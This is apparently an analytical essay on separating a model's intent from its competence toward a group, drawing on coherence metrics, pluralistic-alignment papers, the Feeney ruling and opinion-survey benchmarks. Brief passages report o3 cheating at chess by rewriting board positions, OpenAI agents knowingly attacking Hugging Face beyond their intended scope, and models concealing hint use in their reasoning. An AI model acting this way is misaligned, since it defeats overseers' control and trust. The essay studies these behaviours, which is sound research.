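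An evaluator could also tell the model that correct answers for G matter as much as correct answers for anyone else. If this instruction changes the model's aims but not its abilities, better answers for G suggest that the model had been indifferent. Assuming this is risky, because the instruction may also lead a well-meaning model to think harder and avoid a mistake.

Finally, we can use what we know about training to judge why a model serves a group badly. Developers rarely set out to reward wrong answers to a particular group, so general hostility seems unlikely. Text by and about a small group is often scarce, which makes ineptness plausible. Indifference is harder to dismiss than hostility, because training that averages over all users gives a small group little weight.

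Researchers can also examine a model's activations or retrain it. This gives them evidence beyond the policy that the theorem covers, but they still need assumptions to interpret it. For example, if a few hundred training examples fix the model's answers to G, researchers have to decide whether the examples added knowledge or drew out knowledge the model already had.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

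Some researchers measure whether a model's errors are consistent, which is much easier to observe than intent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reason that a model pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a model that is a "hot mess" should go wrong in different ways. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

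$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average.

For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use a version based on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, written $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $y$ be the distribution that puts all its probability on the correct option, and let $f$ be the model's distribution on one attempt. Then

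$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(y, f)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar{f}) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{f} \,\|\, f)\right]$$

The left side is the error. CE stands for *cross-entropy*, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct option, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attempts. On the right, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The average distribution $\bar{f}$ is a geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiating the results and rescaling them to sum to 1.

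Suppose a model answers a two-option question twice, giving the correct option a probability of 0.9 the first time and 0.1 the second. The geometric mean gives each option 0.5. The error is about 1.20, of which 0.69 is squared bias and 0.51 is variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as total variance divided by total error over a set of questions, which is about 0.42 here. It ranges from 0, where a model's errors are perfectly consistent, to 1, where they are entirely variance.

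Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on science, programming and safety questions. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent. But when the researchers gave models a bigger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a result of trouble with a question than a cause of it.

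The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI systems to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

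### What happens when the usual answer is right

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that the measure can count nearly all of a question's error as variance when the most common answer is correct. In the main experiments on model size, each attempt was a single letter, so each distribution put nearly all its probability on one option. The geometric mean of such distributions puts nearly all its probability on the most common answer, so the bias nearly disappears if that answer is correct.

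Let $\hat{p}_m$ be the share of attempts that give the most common answer and $\hat{p}_g$ the share that give the correct one. For a single question,

$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1 - \hat{p}_m}{1 - \hat{p}_g}$$

A model that is right on eight attempts out of nine has an error-incoherence of 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer on eight attempts and the correct one on the ninth scores only 0.125, even though both models depart from their usual answer exactly once. A larger model's usual answer tends to be correct more often, so error-incoherence can rise with size even when larger models change their answers less often.

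Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures: the entropy of the answers (how spread out they are), the chance that two attempts disagree, how often an attempt departs from the usual answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They also fell on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

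This seriously weakens the claim that larger models become more erratic on hard questions. Error-incoherence is still a valid measure of something narrower, the share of the remaining error that is scatter. The new analysis covers model size but not reasoning length. The proprietary models in the original experiments gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so the simple formula doesn't apply to them directly.

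The problem would be especially misleading when comparing groups. Suppose a model's usual answer is right for most users and wrong for members of G, and it gives a different answer once in nine attempts for both groups. Its error-incoherence would be 1 for most users and 0.125 for G. An evaluator might conclude that the model was pursuing some goal at G's expense, even though it was equally consistent with both groups and had only learned less about G.

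### Stereotypes as errors of ignorance

Hägele and colleagues describe errors that are mostly bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but this interpretation is doubtful even for their own multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times has most likely misunderstood the chemistry. They further divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. But a model can fall short of its training objective because it lacks an ability, so the first kind of bias doesn't imply a motive.

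A stereotype can arise in the same way. Suppose 60% of a community supports a new road, but the model's training data include only five posts by community members, four of which oppose it. The model may learn to answer every time that the community opposes the road. All of its error is then bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

If someone retrained the model many times, each time on five randomly chosen posts, about two thirds of the copies would be trained on a majority in favour. A statistician would attribute most of the error to variance, because it comes from the luck of a small sample. Hägele and colleagues note that they depart from this classical usage. They keep the model fixed and vary only the examples in the prompt and the randomness of its answers, so bad luck in the training data shows up as bias.

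Retraining on a new sample wouldn't help if most of the available text came from outsiders who repeat the same stereotype, since every sample would have the same slant. The model would still be ignorant of the community, and it could exaggerate the difference between two groups for the same reason. People also make highly systematic errors that they presumably don't intend. Anchoring, for example, can make people willing to pay more for chocolate after they write down a high number, such as the last digits of their social security number.

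Inconsistent answers are just as hard to interpret. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. In one experiment, models that had to choose which nation's citizens to save picked each nation with some probability. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A model might therefore give members of G erratic answers because it is indifferent to them, and a well-meaning model that holds a stereotype might give them the same wrong answer every time.

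### Motives without a definition

In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one critic argued that intent alignment is too ill-defined, and that where it is well defined it is too weak to address the urgent part of the problem. The critic gave the example of an inverse reinforcement learning system that makes bad assumptions about human behaviour and infers an entirely wrong reward function. We could say that the system is trying to do what the user wants and is mistaken, or that it is optimising something unrelated. The critic saw no clear line between these descriptions and suspected that the choice depends partly on how we interpret the algorithm.

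Inferring intent from behaviour alone is difficult, and the problem closely resembles that of planners and rewards. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply "intention" or "motive" to an AI system, though he expects the definition to correspond to a more precise concept that researchers have yet to find. He told Wei Dai that cases in which a system knows its user would object are still fairly clear. But a model that serves its intended population badly often can't predict what members of that population would object to.

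Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are more worried about the language researchers use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were very impressed when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. He also asked whether the animals had simply learned that frantic signing brought food sooner.

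Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers are also too quick to rule out mundane explanations such as error. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have just made a bad move. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating.

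They set a useful standard for *deception*, which requires the model to mislead someone while privately representing the truth accurately. A model that repeats a false belief to a member of G doesn't meet this standard if it has no better information.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend separating cheating from accident by checking whether a behaviour is replicable. They compare this to asking whether a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out does so systematically or has made a single mistake. Replication rules out chance but not ignorance, because a player who sees badly on one side of the court will keep making the same wrong call. Wrong calls that nearly always favoured the player would be stronger evidence of cheating.

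Summerfield and colleagues also doubt that words like "pretending" suit a system that can play many roles and may have no identity of its own. This concern is more serious for some models than others. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted how many incompatible positions each model took. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. GPT-4.1 described itself consistently, but a version that researchers had trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. It would be strange to ask what that version was really trying to do. The ordinary models more plausibly have a stable disposition, though Graham and colleagues warn that a good score on their test doesn't establish general coherence.

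### Harm as evidence of misalignment

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a harmful outcome does not show that a system was misaligned, though people often infer this. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He is mainly concerned with the intentions of the people a system is meant to serve. If nobody fixes these in advance, almost any harm can later count as "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure.

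In Großmann's example, an AI system invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The invention might have suited everyone's intentions at the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a standard based on outcomes. He prefers to judge an action by what was knowable at the time, as negligence law does.

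Evidence about what a system recognised at the time is more informative than the damage it did. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were going ahead. This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that the agent could tell what the developers wanted. Summerfield and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may only partly reflect how it reaches a decision. In experiments, models often changed an answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

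Suppose a health service introduces a chatbot, and clinic visits then fall among members of G but not among other patients. The chatbot may have given G worse advice, or the nearest clinic may have closed. Even if the advice was worse, the service can call it a failure of alignment only by comparing it with a goal the service already had, such as explaining symptoms as accurately in G's language as in English. If the explanations fall short of that goal, the service still has to find out whether the chatbot could have given better ones.

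## How the distinction changes when the target is a group

A health service that wants its chatbot to explain symptoms as accurately in G's language as in English has a clear goal, which nearly everyone in G presumably shares. On many other matters, members of a group want different things. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that it is relatively clear what it means to assist one person, but far less obvious what it means to assist several people with conflicting values. This makes it harder to separate intent from competence, though I think we can deal with most of the difficulty by stating explicitly what a model is supposed to do for the group.

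### A group that wants several things

In the Codex test, evaluators compare a model's output with the output its user would prefer. Suppose a model suggests dinners in a community where 60% of people want beef stew, while the other 40% don't eat beef and want bean soup. To say which dish the community prefers, evaluators need a rule for combining its members' wishes, and plausible rules give different answers.

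| Rule | What the model should suggest | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Beef stew every time | Which dish most people want |
| Match the spread of views | Beef stew 60% of the time, at random | The share of people who want each dish |
| Serve the sum of interests with one dish for all | Bean soup every time, if the wrong dish is three times as bad for the 40% | How much the choice matters to each person |
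| Follow each member's own wish | Stew or soup, depending on who asks | What this person wants |

The sum of interests favours soup. In a group of 100, soup leaves each of the 60 beef eaters one unit worse off, or 60 in total, while stew leaves each of the other 40 people three units worse off, or 120 in total. Matching the spread of views means suggesting stew 60% of the time and soup 40% of the time, which gives only 52% of people the dish they want on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Following the majority by suggesting stew every time would raise that to 60%.

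*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names several of these aims. A *distributionally pluralistic* model matches the spread of views. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects whatever perspective someone assigns to it. The paper adds *Overton pluralism*, in which the model presents all the reasonable answers together. In the dinner example, this model would suggest both dishes and let people choose.

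Each aim has drawbacks. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that presenting every reasonable answer can create a false balance if "reasonable" is defined badly. Steering a model towards a population doesn't remove the problem, because its members may still disagree with each other.

A model that always suggests stew could therefore be well-meaning and competent at following the majority. To an evaluator who expected it to match the spread of views, it would look as if it held a stereotype about the community or didn't care about 40% of its members. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that these aims need different kinds of evidence. They also warn that when a prompt names a group, a model may change its answers without representing that group faithfully.

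Even majority preferences can be inconsistent. Korinek and Balwit (2022) recall Condorcet's discovery in *Aligned with Whom?* that one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that any rule that meets a few mild conditions and always turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must let one member dictate the result.

Some groups avoid this problem because they have a procedure for deciding what they want. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that an organised group, such as a company or a committee, can be an agent in its own right, and that its judgements can differ from those of most of its members. Korinek and Balwit also count organisations and governments as agents when it is useful to describe them as pursuing goals. A farmers' cooperative can vote on what it wants from a model and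 tell the developers. People with little schooling have no such procedure, and neither do the speakers of most dialects, so it's much less natural to put them in place of Christiano's H.

A human representative can sincerely try to serve a divided constituency. Suppose a member of parliament represents a district that is split over a new road. She holds meetings, reads letters from constituents and looks for a route that most people could accept. She is easy to distinguish from a colleague who takes money from the construction company, even if nobody can say which vote the district really wants. Trying to serve a group doesn't require a single correct output, as long as some outputs are clearly wrong.

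In Korinek and Balwit's account of alignment with society, members of a society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. A system that chooses B when A is available violates the society's preferences, but choosing either B or C when A is unavailable doesn't. Evaluators can apply the Codex test to the agreed part of the ranking, such as everyone's rejection of spoiled food in the dinner example. Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as groups grow, so the test would probably cover more questions for a village than for a nation.

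Some people go further and argue that a system able to balance one person's conflicting wishes could do the same for a group. Individuals do have conflicting wishes, such as wanting both to save money and to take a holiday, but a person who gives up the holiday keeps the money. In a group, one person may lose while another gains, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that weighing one person's gain against another's loss needs a moral justification of its own.

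### Knowing what everyone wants is not enough

Suppose the community holds a festival at which everyone must eat the same dish, and the model has complete information about what each person wants and how much they care. It still has to choose whether to follow the majority or maximize the total benefit to everyone. Picking the "wrong" rule wouldn't be a factual mistake that more knowledge could correct. It wouldn't necessarily show a lack of good intent either, because people who sincerely want to serve the community can support either rule.

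In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues more generally that we can't work out what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people do or believe. Developers who want a system to learn values from data still have to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who behave very unethically. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. If members of G have only ever known poor clinics, they may ask a chatbot for the name of a painkiller and nothing more. Even an accurate survey of these low expectations couldn't establish whether the model should settle for meeting them.

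There is a mathematical argument for one of the rules. Harsanyi's theorem, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present it, assumes that the AI system and all the people satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the people share the same beliefs about the world. If the system also prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, its utility function must have the form

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

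where $U_i(x)$ is the value of outcome $x$ to person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that person receives. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights favour soup at the festival, but stew wins if a beef eater's loss counts more than twice as much as anyone else's. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, based on what someone would choose if they were equally likely to become any member of society. Many people find this persuasive, but it is a moral argument, and knowing more about the community won't settle it.

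Developers also choose a rule when they train a model, even if they don't discuss it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the usual way of training a model on many people's ratings is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting method that gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. If fish pie is added to the menu, the 60 beef eaters might rank stew first, soup second and pie third, while the other 40 people rank soup first, pie second and stew third. With two points for first place and one for second, soup gets 140 points, stew 120 and pie 40. A model trained this way would favour soup, although most people put stew first. An evaluator who assumed majority rule could easily conclude that the model had failed to learn what the community likes.

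The choice of raters also matters. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a model trained on those raters' judgements to cause harm. One remedy they discuss is to select raters whom the harm would affect most directly. They give a moral reason for this and a practical one, that these people tend to know more about the harm. Deciding whose views should count can therefore change how much a model can learn.

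Korinek and Balwit describe a perfect altruist who operates an AI system on society's behalf. If the altruist is wrong about what society prefers, or if society changes its mind, the supposed altruist becomes a dictator. Korinek and Balwit consider this a significant risk when no democratic process expresses what society prefers. On Christiano's definition, misjudging society's preferences could still be an honest mistake, like buying apples for someone who wants oranges. The person who wanted oranges can complain straight away, but no single citizen can correct the altruist on everyone's behalf. It seems reasonable to expect anyone who sincerely wants to serve a group to give its members some way to object.

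The best reply is to settle the rule before evaluating the model. Once developers, or preferably the group itself, have chosen a rule, what the group wants under that rule is a question of fact. Competence is again the ability to find the answer, and intent is the disposition to act on it. Representatives rely on something similar, since constitutions and elections settle many questions that good intentions alone can't.

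Gabriel thinks the rule should come from a fair process, not from someone's theory of true morality. One option is to look for principles that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People who didn't know whether they ate beef would probably reject a beef-only menu. He also considers voting and other ways of combining individual views, though Arrow's theorem poses a problem for these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer the people affected to negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. A caterer, for example, might have to offer something everyone can eat.

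Settling the rule in advance makes every verdict conditional on that rule. Two evaluators who choose different rules could both measure a model correctly and still disagree about whether it serves G. They should therefore state their rules and include questions on which the rules give different answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a paper about organisations, found that in one domain, models that differed greatly in how well their decision process matched an organisation's values were about equally accurate in their final decisions. So a model that gives the right outputs may be applying a different rule that happens to agree with the chosen one on the test questions.

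### Competence with a group's language and circumstances

Many questions have the same correct answer for everyone, so divisions within the group don't matter for them, but a model may still be able to answer them for some people and not for others. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes poor performance in the language a group uses from poor performance on content about the group. A model might handle Swahili badly, or it might write excellent English but answer questions about Kurdish history less accurately than questions about American history. Both problems often arise because the training data contain too little text by or about the group.

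In an invented example from the same paper, someone asks in Czech whether dolphins are fish or mammals. The model replies that it doesn't know, although it answers the question well in English. Giving the model more facts about Czech people would not help. Conversely, a model that is fluent in Czech might have no information about how to register with a Czech doctor.

Performance can also vary within a language, and Weidinger and colleagues mention dialect, social class, education, age and speech impairments as factors. An average over all English speakers can therefore hide a serious weakness with some of them, as it can in speech recognition. A model can also perform poorly for a large group. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, but in 2021 Weidinger and colleagues gave it as an example of a language for which nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data.

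If a model helps everyone else but fails to help G, it is risky to conclude that it is unwilling, because its ability may not carry over to G. Group-specific competence is still competence in the ordinary sense, since competence is always relative to a task. Nobody thinks a heart surgeon is holding back because they would do a poor job on a knee. Evaluators therefore need to measure the model's competence on the tasks that G actually brings to it.

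To find out what is missing, they can vary the language and the subject separately. If the model answers a question in English but not in Czech, it has the relevant knowledge. It may be unable to understand the Czech question or express the answer in Czech, or it may be able to do both but tend not to try. Weidinger and colleagues mention a workaround that could help separate these explanations, which is to translate the question into English, have the model answer it, and translate the answer back. If the model can do all three steps itself, it could have answered a Czech speaker but didn't. If someone else has to translate, it may have been unable to.

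For questions about the group, the equivalent check is to supply the missing facts and see whether the answers improve.

### One score and two ceilings

The same issue arises when researchers want to measure how much of its ability a model uses. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. It scores 70% on questions from members of G and 80% on comparable questions from other people. Goal-directedness compares the model's improvement over guessing with the largest improvement it is capable of. If the ceiling is the 80% it achieves for other people, its goal-directedness towards G is

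$$\frac{70 - 25}{80 - 25} = \frac{45}{55} \approx 0.82$$

If researchers instead test the necessary skills on G's own inputs and estimate that the model could get at most 70% of G's questions right, the result is

$$\frac{70 - 25}{70 - 25} = 1$$

The model's answers are the same under both ceilings, but it appears to hold back on G under the higher one and to do everything it can under the lower one.

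The 80% ceiling is correct only if the two sets of questions are equally difficult and the model's skill carries over fully to the way members of G write. Either assumption may be false. The model might also perform below its ability for other people, in which case 80% could be too low. With only 100 questions in each set, a gap of ten points could well be due to chance.

The 70% ceiling is too low if the model makes less effort whenever it sees G's dialect, including in the skill tests. Researchers could check by asking the model to reword each of G's questions in standard English before answering. If its score then rises to 78%, the ceiling must be at least 78%, so the model's goal-directedness towards G is at most 45/53, or about 0.85. If a person does the rewording, the 78% includes that person's ability, and 70% may still be the right ceiling for the model alone.

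Researchers who want to know whether the model is holding back on G should use a ceiling for G's own inputs, and try hard to raise it. If they only want to know whether G gets worse answers, they can compare 70% with 80% and don't need a ceiling. A score of 0.82 based on other people's questions can easily be misread as evidence that the model tries less hard for G, when it only shows that G gets worse answers.

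### Less effort, or harm on purpose

When people complain that a model isn't trying to serve G, they usually mean that it tries less hard for G than for others, or that it harms members of G because of who they are. A model that used 82% of its ability for everyone would be holding back somewhat, but it wouldn't be treating G unfairly. Christiano's definition doesn't include this comparison because it involves only one operator.

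The leading American case on what counts as intent towards a group is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above nearly all other candidates, whatever their scores. Helen Feeney got the second highest score on a 1971 exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the rule put her sixth, behind five male veterans. Fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women, according to the encyclopedia entry *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney 442 U.S. 256 (1979)*. *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause* (Weinzweig, 1983) describes *Feeney* as the first sex discrimination case under that clause to depend directly on the impact of a neutrally worded law.

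Feeney argued that the harm to women was so inevitable that the legislature must have intended it. The Court accepted that the legislature must have known that most veterans were men, but upheld the law by seven votes to two. It held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The legislature has to have chosen the policy at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects on women.

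By this standard, a developer who knows that a model gives G worse answers, but releases it anyway because improving them would cost too much, acts in spite of the harm. A model that has learned to save effort, and therefore does badly on questions that take more work, also acts in spite of the harm if those questions happen to be G's. The hostile model described earlier, which is rewarded for giving G wrong answers, would act because of the harm.

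The indifferent model is harder to classify. It gives members of G worse answers because they belong to G, but it gains nothing from the harm itself, so under the Feeney test alone it would have no discriminatory purpose. But the U.S. Supreme Court presumes explicit racial classifications invalid whatever the motive. A model that changes its answer when only the user's group changes is closer to an explicit classification than to the Massachusetts law. The refusals in the biography experiment fit this description, even if Claude meant to protect the people it refused. The legal parallel is limited, though. Weidinger and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law typically doesn't cover social class or educational background, so a less educated user might have no claim.

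A seemingly neutral rule can also sort people by group. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Ted, who develops a résumé-screening system and removes race from the training data to avoid bias. The system learns to rely on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its decisions are still biased. Because the system's disposition can differ from what its developer intended, anyone who attributes intent towards a group needs to specify whether they mean the developer's or the model's.

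Some of the evidence in Feeney has a counterpart for models. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that the preference disadvantaged 1,867,000 men as well as 2,954,000 women. He thought this refuted the claim that its purpose was to benefit men as a class. If a model gives worse answers to everyone who makes spelling mistakes, and many of those people are outside G, hostility to G is an unlikely explanation. The majority also relied on the history of the law, which had begun as help for Civil War veterans. For a model, the closest equivalent is a record of what its developers rewarded during training.

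The majority accepted that consequences as inevitable as these can support a strong inference that the legislature wanted them, but said that an inference is "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". In this case, the history and the law's legitimate purpose outweighed that inference. An evaluator could likewise treat a large, persistent gap as a good reason to investigate a model's disposition, but not as proof of hostility.

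The Court also said that discriminatory intent can't be calibrated, since it either influenced a decision or it didn't. Goal-directedness, by contrast, is a matter of degree. A score of 0.82 means that the model left some of its ability unused. It doesn't indicate why, so it doesn't mean that the model is 18% hostile to G.

Intent towards a group can be comparative and still be distinct from competence. Researchers can measure goal-directedness separately for G and for everyone else, using a different ceiling for each, and compare the two. Suppose the model scores 70% on G's questions, where its ceiling is 70%, and 80% on other people's, where its ceiling is 90%. Measured from a baseline of 25%, its goal-directedness is 1 for G and 55/65, or about 0.85, for everyone else. It uses more of its ability for G but still gives G worse answers, like a representative who works hardest for a village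 whose language she barely speaks. Members of G would still have good reason to complain, but about the developers who left the model without the ability it needed.

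## Survey comparisons of what models know about groups and how they answer

To judge whether a model uses all of its ability for a group, researchers need a separate estimate of that ability. Opinion polls seem to offer one, because a model can both state how a group would answer a poll question and answer it as if it were a member of the group. If the statement is accurate but the answers are not, the model may seem to be holding back ability. There are at least two other explanations. The model may be bad at producing varied answers, or the training that turned it into an assistant may have narrowed them.

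### Scoring a model against a poll

Suppose 55% of a group want to close their town centre to cars and 45% don't. Researchers ask one model 100 times to answer as a member of the group, and it says yes every time. They ask another model how the group would answer, and it states 52% yes and 48% no. A common way to compare these answers with the poll is the *total variation distance*,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|P(i) - Q(i)\right|$$

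where $P(i)$ is the share of the group that chose option $i$ and $Q(i)$ is the model's share. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It is also the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make them match. The model that always says yes gets (0.45 + 0.45)/2 = 0.45, and the model that states 52/48 gets (0.03 + 0.03)/2 = 0.03.

A model that knew nothing about the group and split its answers evenly would get a distance of 0.05, which is almost as good. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything about a closely divided group.

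Total variation distance also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets a distance of 1, and so does a model that always answers "not at all". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* therefore uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale. In this example, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Dividing it by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score, which is about 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second.

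### From OpinionQA to the knowledge-to-simulation gap

That paper introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers took the probabilities of the letters that stood for the answer options and rescaled them to sum to 1.

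When the prompt named no group, every model's answers were further from overall US opinion than those of any of the 60 groups. For most models, this gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

The researchers then tried *steering* the models by describing a group in the prompt. They used 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, and for each question they kept whichever of three descriptions worked best. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt. But they tended to improve by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched some groups worse than others.

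OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the newest models at the time, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates, but they didn't reflect the disagreement within either group.

This could mean that the model didn't know how divided these groups were, or that it knew but its answers didn't reflect it. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tried to separate these two possibilities by getting a distribution from each model in three ways: reading its token probabilities, asking it to write a sequence of 30 answers, and asking it to state percentages.

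The first test used a biased coin. The prompt told the model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip, so the model had all the information it needed. Its token probabilities were still badly wrong, but the percentages it stated and the 30-flip sequences it wrote were much closer to the probability given in the prompt.

The method mattered just as much on real surveys. Meister and colleagues used questions from OpinionQA, questions from international polls, and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. When GPT-4 stated percentages, its average total variation distance from the groups' answers was 0.229. The distance was 0.278 when it wrote sequences of 30 answers and 0.550 when it was measured from token probabilities. Splitting the answers evenly would have given a distance of 0.363, so anyone who looked only at the token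 probabilities would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 knew nothing about these groups.

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the sequences and the stated percentages the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{TVD of the sequence}}{\text{TVD of the stated percentages}} - 1$$

For GPT-4 the gap is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Some of the gap is inevitable, because 30 answers are a small sample. Even 30 random draws from a group's true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, and a model that sampled perfectly from its stated percentages would still show a gap.

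The much larger error in GPT-4's token probabilities came mostly from overconfidence. When Meister and colleagues flattened the probabilities without changing which option came first, the distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273. The same adjustment lowered Llama 3 70B's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469, so its probabilities must have been wrong in some other way too.

These models did not know the groups well. On the two surveys of Americans, GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowdworkers who guessed at the same questions. People are known to be poor judges of what the other party thinks, so a model can do better than they do without being very accurate.

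The models also relied on stereotypes. When researchers asked them to answer as Democrats, 25% of their answers about whether they would read a given book were "very likely", compared with 12% of real Democrats' answers. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions brought their answers much closer to the group's, which suggests that they had lacked some information about the group as well as failing to express what they had.

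### When the stated answer and the given answer differ

In the town-centre example, both models favour yes and differ only in how strongly. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared two distributions from the same model. The *knowledge distribution* is the percentages the model states for a group, and the *behaviour distribution* is its token probabilities when it answers as a member of that group. The researchers found that the two often favour different options. In their illustration of the format, a model states that 40% of a group would call family "very important" and 35% "rather important", but it gives "rather important" a probability of 0.65 when it answers the question itself.

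Liu and colleagues tested three open models with 70 billion, 72 billion and 32 billion parameters on the World Values Survey, using answers from 66 countries and regions. They prompted the models for an answer from a typical respondent in a given country. The most likely option differed between the two distributions for 37% of the questions.

The most likely option in the behaviour distribution was about as accurate as the one in the knowledge distribution, so the result above does not show that the models knew the right answer and gave another one. Liu and colleagues scored each option against the group's most common answer, with partial credit for a neighbouring option. Averaged over the three models, the behaviour distribution scored 0.787 and the knowledge distribution 0.788. When the two disagree about which answer is most popular, there is no general reason to trust the stated percentages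 over the behaviour. The partial credit may hide some differences, but not a large and consistent advantage for either distribution.

The knowledge distribution better reflected how divided people are. Liu and colleagues measured this by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if all answers are the same and 1 if they are spread evenly over the options. Human answers averaged 0.77. The models' stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and their token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. When percentages are this even, the leading option is often only a few points ahead, so some of the 37% may be near ties that a small change of wording could reverse.

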